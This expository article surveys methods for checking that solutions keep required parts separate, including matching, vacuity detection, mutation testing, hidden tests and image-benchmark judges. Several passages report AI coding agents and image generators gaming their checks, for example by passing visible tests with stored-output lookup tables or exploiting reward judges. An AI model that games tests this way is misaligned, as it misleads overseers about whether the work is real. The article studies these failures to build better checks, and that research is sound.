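In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) made blends with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model whose hybrids Chen and colleagues counted as errors. One of their four methods switches between the two prompts at every denoising step. They asked 100 people to evaluate blends of 22 pairs of concepts rather than relying on an automatic score. No method was best for every kind of pair, and the order of the prompts and the random starting noise both affected the results.

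### When separateness is the purpose

Some requirements exist only because somebody wants two separate things, often to protect against failure. Suppose each of an aircraft's two engines fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on one flight in a million. But if both depend on a single fuel pump that fails on one flight in 10,000, the aircraft loses both engines about 100 times as often. This design would still satisfy a distinctness constraint on the engines, because they are different engines.

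Another reason to use separate elements is that someone may later want to remove one of them. A wall that divides two rooms and also carries the floor above saves material, but the owner can't simply knock it down to make one large room.

The parts also need to be separate when their number serves as evidence. For example, a candidate may need 500 signatures to stand for election, to show that many people support them. If one supporter filled every line of the form, the signatures would show only that person's support.

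Independent review serves two of these purposes. It guards against the author's mistakes, and the second signature is evidence that somebody else has looked. Appointing a different person as reviewer provides the second signature but doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught, because two people can make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some analyses of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986.

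Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

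The versions were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one. Shared failures therefore reduced the improvement from more than 600-fold to 19-fold.

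Versions can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Independence would give only the first term. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability 10%, and that no version fails on the others. A single version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Independence predicts that two versions will fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

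Algirdas Avižienis, who pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues argued that a more rigorous development process would have prevented many of the shared faults in the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that critics had misrepresented their work, and that they had tested the assumption of independence, not whether N-version programming was useful.

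The criticism limits how far the numbers apply, since the experiment used students and a single problem, and a better process might well make shared failures rarer. It is a weaker objection to the main result, because as long as some inputs are harder than others for everybody, separately written versions will tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates will make the system look safer than it is.

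### What would the requester lose?

For each pair of requirements, the writer can ask what the requester would lose if one element met both. The answer helps to identify which property has to differ between the two elements, and the writer can then add a condition on that property. If two elements depend on something else, as two engines might depend on the same fuel pump, the writer can ask the same question about that dependency.

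A portrait of someone's cat and dog needs two bodies, one for each pet, because a hybrid would fail to depict at least one of them. A hybrid would suit a toy designer who wants a character with features of both animals, and two separate animals would spoil the design.

If a report's author also reviews it, the office loses a chance to catch the author's mistakes. The reviewer should be someone else, preferably someone unlikely to share the author's misunderstandings. The same applies to coding agents that test their own work, as the hidden tests in *FeatureArc* showed.

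If a planner books three dinners at one restaurant, the loss depends on the traveller. A tourist who wants to try the local food loses two chances to do so. A traveller with a severe allergy who has found one safe kitchen may prefer to go back every night. The planner should therefore ask the traveller, or let them switch off the rule against repeats.

The warehouse robot that must visit zones A and B may lose nothing by stopping once where the zones overlap. If its purpose is to read one label visible from anywhere in zone A and another visible from anywhere in zone B, it can read both from the overlap, and requiring two stops would only waste time. But if it has to check each zone's floor for spills, a single stop could leave most of both floors unchecked.

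## Which checks catch merged, duplicated and overlapping parts?

Once writers know what the requester would lose if one element met two requirements, they need a check that detects the loss. These checks range from a quick test of each part to inspection by a person, and most of the quick ones catch only one kind of fault.

### Testing each part

A per-part check catches missing parts but not merged, duplicated, overlapping or unconnected ones. It also rejects a correct solution if one of its tests fails to detect a part that is present.

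*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a check can depend on the names it uses. Its checker looks for each object in a picture under several names, so for "albatross" it also searches for "seabird" and "large bird". When it was limited to the names in the prompt, its scores fell by 43 to 76%, probably because the detector missed many objects. But broad names make merging easier, since one large bird could count as both "an albatross" and "a pelican".

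### Comparing pairs

The next three checks compare elements two at a time.

A distinctness constraint catches one person signing as both author and reviewer, but not two dinners at the same restaurant or two atoms at the same point. It also rejects sharing that the requester would have welcomed.

A similarity limit rejects two elements that are too alike. This is easy when only one property matters, as in TravelPlanner's rule against repeated restaurants, but harder for text. Suppose somebody asks for seven separate points about a housing tax. A simple checker could divide the number of words that two points share by the number of different words they contain between them:

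| Two points | Shared words | Different words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rents will rise for tenants" and "Tenants will pay higher rents" | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| "The tax will hurt small landlords" and "The tax will hurt small builders" | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

Any similarity limit that rejects the first pair, which makes the same point twice, also rejects the second, which makes two different points. A measure of meaning would do better, but no similarity limit can catch a single hybrid animal, because there is no second animal to compare it with. A similarity limit also wrongly rejects wanted copies, such as a spare pump.

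A separation limit requires elements to be a minimum distance apart, or limits how much space or time they share. It catches overlap, as the minimum distances in AlphaEvolve's geometric searches did. It misses duplicates that are far enough apart, such as two dinners at the same restaurant on different days. It also rejects correct solutions whose elements belong close together.

### Giving each requirement its own element

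A distinctness constraint can compare two witnesses only after someone has identified them. Often several elements could satisfy a requirement, so the checker has to work out whether each requirement can be assigned a different element.

This is a *bipartite matching* problem. Each requirement is a dot on the left, each element is a dot on the right, and an edge connects each requirement to every element that could satisfy it. The checker accepts only if it can choose one edge for each requirement, with no two sharing an element.

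Hall's theorem, which also governs the all-different constraint, gives the exact condition. For every group W of requirements,

|N(W)| ≥ |W|

where N(W) is the set of elements that could satisfy at least one requirement in the group, and the bars mean "the number of". Ten requirements form 1,023 groups, but the checker doesn't have to go through them all. It can use this procedure:

1. Start with no elements assigned.
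2. Take a requirement that has no element. If an element that could satisfy it is free, assign that element and go on to the next requirement.
3. If every suitable element is taken, try to move the requirement that holds one of them to another element. That may mean moving a third requirement, and so on. If such a chain ends at a free element, make all the moves.
4. If no chain ends at a free element, reject the solution. The requirements reached in this search outnumber the elements available to them by one, so they break Hall's condition.

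Suppose Ana is qualified to write, review and approve a report, and Ben is qualified to write and approve. The procedure first makes Ana the author. Only Ana can review, so it then makes her the reviewer and Ben the author. Either could be the approver, but both are taken and neither can be freed. The procedure rejects the solution and reports that there are only two people for three roles.

Matching catches different failures depending on what counts as an element. A plan with three dinners at the same restaurant passes if the elements are bookings but fails if they are restaurants.

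### A hybrid and a cat lying on a dog

For example, a detector might output "cat" with confidence 0.8 and "dog" with confidence 0.7 for a picture of a cat-dog hybrid. The area shared by the two bounding boxes might be 95% of the total area they cover. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the per-part check would accept the picture.

If the checker treats boxes that overlap by more than 90% as one element, both requirements have an edge to that element and no other. Only one requirement can be matched to it, so the checker rejects the picture.

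The same rule can reject a correct picture. Imagine a cat lying across a dog so that their bodies form an X. Each body reaches from one corner of the X to the opposite one, so the boxes around them are almost identical. An *object mask*, the set of pixels that a program assigns to an object, follows the outline of the visible body instead. The masks of the two animals barely overlap:

| | Hybrid | Cat lying across a dog |
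|---|---|---|
| Overlap of boxes | 95% | 93% |
| Overlap of masks | 94% | 3% |
| Per-part check | accepts | accepts |
| Matching with boxes | rejects | rejects wrongly |
| Matching with masks | rejects | accepts |

Comparing the boxes' centres would not help, because the centres nearly coincide too. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their checker. It uses box centres, so it can't tell whether one object is behind or in front of another.

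Masks can fail as well. If the program assigns the hybrid's head to "cat" and its body to "dog", the masks don't overlap and the hybrid passes.

### Removing one element

Another check removes the part of the output that meets one requirement, then tests whether the rest still meets the others. If a picture must show a cat and a dog, an editing program could erase the cat and fill the gap with background. A separate dog would still be there, but if the picture showed only a cat-dog hybrid, erasing it would remove both animals. The check may wrongly reject a picture of a cat lying across a dog, because erasing the cat would leave a gap in the middle of the dog.

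To check a program, the tester deletes the code for one feature and reruns the tests for the others. If a single lookup table produces all the answers, deleting it makes every test fail. But good programs also share code, so this check can penalise the shared structure that SpecBench's database needed. Copies and overlapping elements usually pass. For example, cancelling Monday's dinner leaves Tuesday's booking at the same restaurant in place.

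The tests for the deleted feature are also informative, because they should now fail. Ma and colleagues used this check to show that a demo page didn't use its library's code.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a formal specification of eligibility rules, and another writes a program that is supposed to work out eligibility independently. The program can pass by calling the specification's own eligibility test, which merges the two parts because the same logic then serves as both. The researchers search the code for such calls and subtract them from the count of agreements. Deleting the specification's test would also expose the merging, because the program would stop working.

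### Using the parts together

Composition tests, such as SpecBench's held-out tests, are the most direct way to find parts that exist separately but don't work together. But ten features form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a tester has to choose which to test and will miss any faults in the rest.

Duplicates can pass a composition test, since a traveller can eat at the same restaurant three nights in a row without any booking failing. The test can also reject a correct program if it requires something the specification leaves open. For example, if a query doesn't say how to order the rows, a test that requires alphabetical order will reject some databases that work properly.

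### Inspection by a person or a judging model

A person can notice faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Pramanik and colleagues had four people rate how well 500 pictures matched their prompts. The raters agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between their average rating and the SANEval score was only 0.22, or 0.10 without rounding the average. GenEval's correlation with the ratings was slightly below zero. These automatic scores are therefore a poor substitute for looking at individual pictures.

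Inspection by a model is cheaper, and ArtifactReward is one example. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested models on a different kind of inspection. They gave each model mathematical statements in ordinary notation, along with translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and had it judge whether the translations were faithful. One of their datasets had 289 incorrect translations and 182 correct ones:

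| Judge | Incorrect translations accepted | Correct translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one at a time | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, in batches of 16 | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one at a time | 25% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in batches of 16 | 30% | 11% |

Judging in batches saves money but misses more errors. The figures are for mathematics, so they don't show how well these models would spot a hybrid animal.

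### Vacuity detection

*Vacuity detection* looks for a specification that a solution satisfies for a trivial reason, whereas the checks so far look for faults in the solution. The method comes from *model checking*, in which a program proves that a design, such as a computer chip, satisfies a formula for every possible input.

Suppose a chip is checked against the formula "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". A chip that never receives a request satisfies the formula vacuously, even if the part that sends acknowledgements is broken. Ilan Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. According to Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing*, Beer's team also found that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the assumptions about the chip's surroundings.

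Under Beer and colleagues' definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything at all without changing the verdict. Nobody can try every replacement, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed that it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The example can be written as

G(¬req ∨ F ack)

where G means "at every moment", F means "now or later", and ∨ means "or". Replacing "ack" with "false" gives G ¬req, which means that no request ever arrives. If the chip satisfies this formula as well, acknowledgements had nothing to do with the original pass. Replacing "req" with "true" gives G F ack, which means that another acknowledgement is always still to come, whether or not anybody makes a request.

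The same method exposes GenProg's empty list. The tests required each number in the output to be no larger than the next. An empty list would still pass if "no larger than the next" were replaced with "false", so the pass is vacuous.

Vacuity detection catches some degenerate solutions but not merging, so it misses a cat-dog hybrid. In ∃x Cat(x) ∧ ∃y Dog(y), replacing either Cat(x) or Dog(y) with "false" makes the whole formula false, because nothing can satisfy "false". Both halves therefore affect the result, and the check passes even though one animal satisfies both.

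Ball and Kupferman extend the idea to tests. If the specification is a small program that checks the output, a test suite passes vacuously when some branch of that program never runs. For example, a checker for a sorting program may have a branch for repeated numbers. If no test list contains a repeat, the suite doesn't test that branch. Either the suite needs more tests or repeats can never occur.

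Engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. A chip that sends acknowledgements all the time satisfies G F ack, and its designer may be happy with that. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Vacuity in practice* and propose a narrower definition of vacuity, based on conditions that never arise. They report that, in their experience, vacuity of this kind always indicates a real fault. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that, under one common definition, the verdict can also change when somebody alters a part of the design that has nothing to do with the formula.

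### Vacuous rules and theorems

Vacuity also occurs outside chip design. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines rules for refusing requests to a computer system. The basic check is that no rule refuses a request the system should grant. A rule that applies to no requests passes automatically, as 12 of the 113 rules did. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but none of the 16 private receivers in the system was registered. The remedy is to also check that each rule applies to at least one request, which needs no extra pass because the program already goes through all the requests.

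AI models can write vacuous theorems. *Lean-GAP* (2026) searched AI-written Lean statements for eleven suspicious patterns, such as a theorem that states only that something exists, with no conditions on it. Lean accepts such statements because they are trivially true. The search flagged 0.6% to 4.6% of statements, depending on the model.

A theorem is also vacuous if its conditions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Mei and Douglas test for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the proof still works. In one case, the original text listed the zeros of a function in order of distance from the origin, while the AI-written version required their horizontal coordinates to increase. No list of all the zeros could satisfy that condition. Every judging model in the comparison accepted the statement, and only this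 test caught the error.

The check raised many false alarms, though. Of the 39 statements it flagged in three other collections, 21 were acceptable. It could look only for trivial proofs in two of the collections, because its test for contradictions needs a finished proof.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of test with removal. Its tool deletes one condition of a theorem at a time and checks whether the theorem still holds. If it does, the condition was unnecessary, which may mean that the theorem differs from what its author intended. In a test on 1,527 statements, 88 to 96% of those flagged by the tool's evidence were unfaithful to the original. These percentages don't measure how many unfaithful statements the tool missed.

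### Mutation testing

Vacuity detection changes the specification and keeps the system the same, and mutation testing does the reverse. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the tests on the changed program, called a *mutant*. The tests "kill" the mutant if at least one of them fails. Otherwise, the mutant survives. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

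The three tests of the calculator function are "2+3", "4×5" and "(7)". A mutant that replaces addition with subtraction fails the first test because it returns −1. Another mutant gives addition and multiplication equal priority and works from left to right. It passes all three tests but calculates "2+3×4" as 20 instead of 14, so the suite needs a composition test.

Mutants can also test a formal specification. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes down what each piece of code must do, and a verifier proves that the code does it. If the verifier also accepts a mutant, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real programs. They examined some of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

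*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) proves that some specifications are *weak*, meaning that two programs can both satisfy the specification yet give different results for the same input. One example program calculates how many rungs somebody must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the result not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A mutated version of the program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

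The researchers applied the method to two collections used to test how well AI models write specifications. In the first, among files with a single piece of code, 70.2% of the specifications labelled "strong" were weak. In the second, people had labelled the 218 specifications and mislabelled 20 of them. Nineteen of those 20 were weak specifications labelled as strong, so human inspection also misses this fault.

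A weak specification can be acceptable. Someone who asks for any shortest route between two towns doesn't mind which one they get, and "a cat and a dog" allows many different pictures. The definition can be used to identify specifications that leave something open, but a person still has to decide whether what is left open matters.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines whether mutation scores predict how well AI-written tests find real bugs, using 101,123 tests from 11 models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. For tests written from correct code, the correlation between models' average mutation scores and the average number of bugs they found was 0.86. Among test suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. A mutation score can therefore help somebody choose a model,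 but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite from that model is good.

Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is correct. In one example, a faulty function reported that two identical pieces of text were different because the program stored them in different formats. A model that wrote a test from this code treated the wrong answer as correct. Similarly, an agent that writes tests from a program with merged features may write tests that require those features to be merged.

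Some mutants survive because the change has no visible effect, and a target for the mutation score then rejects good tests. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) used surviving mutants to improve AI-written checks for seven hardware designs. Six designs reached scores of 90 to 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, stayed at 36.8% because some changes to its timing had no effect within the steps the proof covered.

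### Planting a merged solution

Ordinary mutation tools make small changes to code, so a high mutation score doesn't show that the tests would catch merging, duplication or overlap. A tester can plant those faults, for example by replacing a separate cat and dog in a picture with a hybrid, and see whether the checker's verdict changes. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they compared rewards on pairs of clean and flawed pictures.

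*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes Meta's ACH system, which creates versions of a program with particular kinds of fault, called mutants, and then writes tests that detect them. A tester could use the same approach to catch merged features.

Planted faults would be especially useful where there is little evidence. In the table, entries marked "tested" rest on at least one experiment, and those marked "argued" rest on reasoning alone. The experiments come from different fields, so a result for restaurants or polygons may not hold for pictures or text.

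| Check | Merging | Duplication | Overlap | Unconnected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-part check | No (tested) | No (tested) | No (argued) | No (tested) |
| Distinctness constraint or matching | Yes, if the checker can tell one element from two (argued) | Only if copies count as one element (argued) | No (argued) | No (argued) |
| Similarity limit | No (argued) | Yes, for exact repeats (tested) | No (argued) | No (argued) |
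| Separation limit | Sometimes (argued) | No (argued) | Yes (tested) | No (argued) |
| Removal and recheck | Yes, but it also flags proper sharing (argued) | No (argued) | No (argued) | Only parts that nothing uses (tested) |
| Composition test | Sometimes (tested) | Rarely (argued) | Sometimes (argued) | Yes, for the combinations tried (tested) |
| Inspection by a person or model | Often (tested on visible flaws in general) | If the inspector knows that repeats are unwanted (argued) | Often, if the overlap is visible (argued) | Sometimes (argued) |

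## Do the checks still work when the optimizer is selected to pass them?

An audit applies a check to finished work, whereas a search uses the check to decide which attempts to keep. A pass after a search is therefore weaker evidence that the work meets the requirements, even if the check makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases.

Suppose an image generator gets 200 prompts that each ask for two animals. On 100 easy prompts, half its pictures are correct and 1% are hybrids that fool the check. On 100 hard prompts, 1% are correct and 1% are hybrids that fool the check. The check rejects everything else. The generator either draws one picture per prompt or tries up to 32 times and stops at the first picture that passes:

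| | Pictures accepted | Correct | Hybrids | Hybrids as a share of accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53 | 51 | 2 | 4% |
| Up to 32 attempts | 148 | 122 | 26 | 17% |

The search more than doubles the number of correct pictures. But it finishes the easy prompts quickly and makes most of its attempts on the hard ones, where a false pass is as likely as a real one.

The risk grows when the optimizer builds on whatever passed. Training on the check's results makes accepted hybrids more common, so the 1% rises. A search for the highest score can also select a fake over an unfinished but genuine attempt, as AIDE did when it chose the lookup table over the real C compiler.

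### Showing coding agents more tests

If the agents in SpecBench neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, showing them such tests should narrow the gap between their visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues compared three visible suites: the usual tests of single features, those tests plus composition tests, and a "full coverage" suite whose composition tests were about as hard as the held-out ones. The held-out tests stayed the same.

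Adding composition tests cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. According to the researchers, richer tests help an agent that could already build the combinations but had no signal to do so. When the combinations are hard to build, the extra tests place conflicting demands on closely connected code and can backfire.

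This is plausible, but the paper reports only the gaps in this experiment, not the two scores behind each one. Changing the visible tests can change the gap even if the program stays the same. Suppose a database passes every single-feature test and 65% of the held-out tests, so its gap is 35 points. If composition tests make up three-quarters of a new visible suite, and the same database passes 65% of them, its visible score falls to 74% and its gap to 9 points. If the improvement was real, it amounted to about three of the task's 11 held-out tests.

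On the C compiler, the gap between visible and held-out scores grew with harder visible tests, although it should have shrunk in the same way. Unless the visible score rose, the held-out score must have fallen by at least 25 points. Conflicting demands could explain that, if repairs for one test broke something else. Memorisation could also explain it, because a table of stored outputs can hold the answers to composition tests as easily as any others. If the result averages only a few runs, one more lookup table could account for most of the change.

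The tasks where the gap barely moved fit the explanation least well. If the combinations were too hard, agents would also fail the visible composition tests, which would lower the visible score and narrow the gap. A steady gap suggests that agents passed the visible combinations but failed the hidden ones, or that there were too few new tests to affect the score much. Running the old and new programs on both visible suites would help distinguish these possibilities.

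### Letting the search run longer

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap at each step of the search, to see whether agents that start with brittle programs eventually repair them. The typical gap (the average over the middle half of runs) never reached zero for any agent. Codex and Claude Code began with smaller gaps than OpenCode did, but theirs grew late in the search. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often grew.

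The gap can grow even when a program improves. A program that goes from passing 50% of visible tests and 45% of held-out tests to passing 98% and 70% has improved on both, but its gap has grown from 5 points to 28. The experiment shows that extra steps don't reliably close the gap, but it doesn't show that they make the programs worse.

An appendix to the SpecBench paper describes an earlier study by the same team that measured this more directly. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics chip. They could see how fast a kernel ran alone, but not how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks in which the kernel got faster but training did not rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

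Some of that rise may have an innocent cause. A task with no visible gain at step 10 can't count as a failure until it shows one, so the share of failures can grow just because agents make progress on more tasks. A kernel can also be truly faster but take up too little of the training time for the speedup to matter.

In the same study, agents reviewed their own work for signs of exploitation. Reviewing after every visible improvement reduced the share on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped on the kernel tasks, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not. That pattern has no obvious explanation, so some of the benefit may be due to chance.

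### GenEval's perfect score

Image benchmarks can also become less useful because the generators change while the grader stays the same. In March 2026, *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 100% on GenEval's two-object prompts. The method starts from FLUX.1-dev, which scored 81% alone. It generates eight pictures per round, has a model compare the best one with a list of requirements, and uses any failures to rewrite the prompt or edit the picture. It chose pictures using a scoring model other than GenEval's detector, so it didn't search against the grader directly. But even a perfect score is weak evidence that the method avoids merging objects, because a hybrid of the two can pass GenEval.

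Another search method scored lower, at 90% overall, but most of its failures may have been GenEval's mistakes. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) had GPT-5.5 review 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had failed, and it judged 190 of them correct, including all 16 from the two-object prompts. The published percentages imply four pictures for each of the 553 prompts, so accepting these verdicts would raise the overall score to about 98%. The review didn't cover pictures that GenEval had passed, so it couldn't find hybrids that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

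Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, asked people to judge both passes and failures. Three people looked at each picture from eight image models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Image model | GenEval's score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
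| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The researchers call this growing disagreement *benchmark drift*. GenEval's detector was trained on an older collection of photographs and works less well on images from newer models.

A low score may therefore be due more to the grader's errors than to the generator's. Gemini scores below Bagel on GenEval but more than five points above it when people do the grading. When a score is so high that most of the remaining failures are the grader's mistakes, a developer who raises it further is mainly selecting pictures that the detector recognises.

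A high score doesn't rule out false passes either. The difference between the two columns is a net figure, so a grader that is too strict overall can still accept some bad pictures. Even the human scores may include some hybrids, because people judged separately whether a picture matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, and only the first judgment counted.

Saturation can also hide real progress. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on a per-part check, the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a picture satisfies. The version trained for 2,500 steps scored 0.90 on GenEval, only slightly above the standard version's 0.87, but on the harder GenEval++ it scored 0.69 to the standard version's 0.49. Training against a per-part check can evidently improve results on a different test, although neither benchmark reports hybrids separately.

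### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a replacement. Its 800 prompts contain 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, relations or numbers. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. For each atom, the model Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about the picture, and the grader records the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with n atoms, the main score is the geometric mean:

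(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

To test the score, the researchers calculated how often it ranks a picture that people judged correct above one they judged wrong. It did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. But it is more generous than people are about whether an entire prompt is correct:

| Image model | Prompts fully correct, according to people | GenEval 2 score |
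|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0% | 44.6% |

The geometric mean probably explains part of this. If four atoms score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.10, the picture is almost certainly wrong, but it still gets 0.61.

GenEval 2 gives hybrids more chances to appear than GenEval did. Half of its 40 objects are people or animals, so about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs should consist of two of them. But "and" does not count as an atom, so it produces no question. A hybrid may fail a question about number or position, but no question checks whether two named animals are separate animals.

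Scores have risen quickly. Mun and colleagues report 42% for FLUX.2-dev, a newer open model, without search. The smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 34% alone, 52% with RAISE and 71% with EPIC. EPIC breaks the prompt into separate conditions and keeps editing or redrawing the picture until it meets them all.

EPIC uses a larger Qwen3-VL model for some of its checks, so its gain may come from finding pictures that Qwen models score highly. But when the researchers let the Qwen model do all the checking, the score fell to 64%, so the gain depends mainly on other tools. Still, nobody has confirmed the gain on GenEval 2 with human judges. In a blind comparison on another prompt set, DrawBench, 25 volunteers showed no significant preference for EPIC's pictures over those of any of the four alternatives. EPIC's gains in automatic scores on DrawBench were also small, so this result doesn't refute the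 larger gain on GenEval 2.

### Keeping some tests hidden

Hidden tests are the best-supported way to *detect* the problem, and most of the evidence comes from SpecBench. Researchers who train image and language models take a similar precaution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its strongest judge out of training and uses it only for evaluation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge and a second judge made by a different developer.

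A second judge helps if a generator has learned to exploit the first one's quirks. But in that paper, both judges answer the same questions, so a hybrid that satisfies every question should satisfy both judges.

Hidden tests also stop being a reliable check once somebody uses their results to choose between versions. Suppose 20 equally good programs each have an independent 50% chance of passing each of 11 hidden tests. The best scorer then has a 49% chance of passing at least nine. A developer who picks that program and reports its score will make it look much better than it is. Choosing with one hidden suite and reporting the result from another avoids this.

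### Changing the judge

Image benchmarks need their judges replaced even if nobody optimizes against them. Kamath and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each judge agreed well with people on image models older than itself and less well on newer ones. Asking about each atom separately reduced this decline, but the researchers think GenEval 2 may still drift eventually. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, so developers also need to keep old images and regrade them with the new judge.

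Developers can patch the judge during training when they notice an exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds penalties for known faults. One is for garbled text that nobody requested, which a judge can detect from a single picture. Another is for excessive photorealism, which is easier to detect by comparing the new picture with one from the generator before training. The same model gives the ordinary rewards and decides these penalties, so neither will account for a flaw that the model can't detect.

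Somebody has to notice a fault before it can be patched. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on one preference score got a high reward while breaking the prompt's requirements. Separate scores for those requirements revealed the problem. Stopping the training early limits the damage but, as Ba and colleagues point out, does not remove the cause.

### Making merged solutions impossible to express

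The format of a solution can sometimes prevent merging. If an office lists each role with a person's name beside it, the same name can appear twice. If it lists each person once, with space for one role, nobody can hold two roles. An optimizer can't exploit an option that the format doesn't contain, although it could still invent a second record for the same person.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with pictures, in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*. Their prompts describe coloured circles, squares and triangles. A program finds each connected region of one colour and classifies its shape, so a red circle can't also count as a blue square. Some prompts require each object of one kind to be inside a *different* object of another kind, which is a distinctness constraint. The checker uses fixed rules instead of a trained model,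 so it has no learned preferences to exploit.

Training on these scores raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on such prompts from 2.8% to 28.3%. The same kind of checker gave both the rewards and the final scores, so the improvements in counting and position on ordinary prompts are better evidence. The researchers didn't test the effect of separate regions alone. They had to add a penalty to stop the generator from concentrating on one easy requirement and ignoring the rest, so fixed rules don't prevent every exploit.

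The method doesn't yet extend to cats and dogs, because no simple rule about pixels can identify them. As a partial substitute, when EPIC's detector finds two differently named objects in almost exactly the same region, EPIC keeps only the one with higher confidence. A lone hybrid would then count as a cat or a dog but not both, and the search would continue. Mun and colleagues didn't measure how much this rule helps. Like a comparison of masks, the rule can miss a hybrid that the detector splits in two.

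The parts of a program such as the SQL database need a shared format so that they can work together. For example, a developer could require every feature to take a table as input and return a table. GROUP BY could then work on whatever JOIN produces, including columns from both original tables. SpecBench's experiments varied the tests, the agents and the length of the search, but didn't compare program structures imposed in advance.
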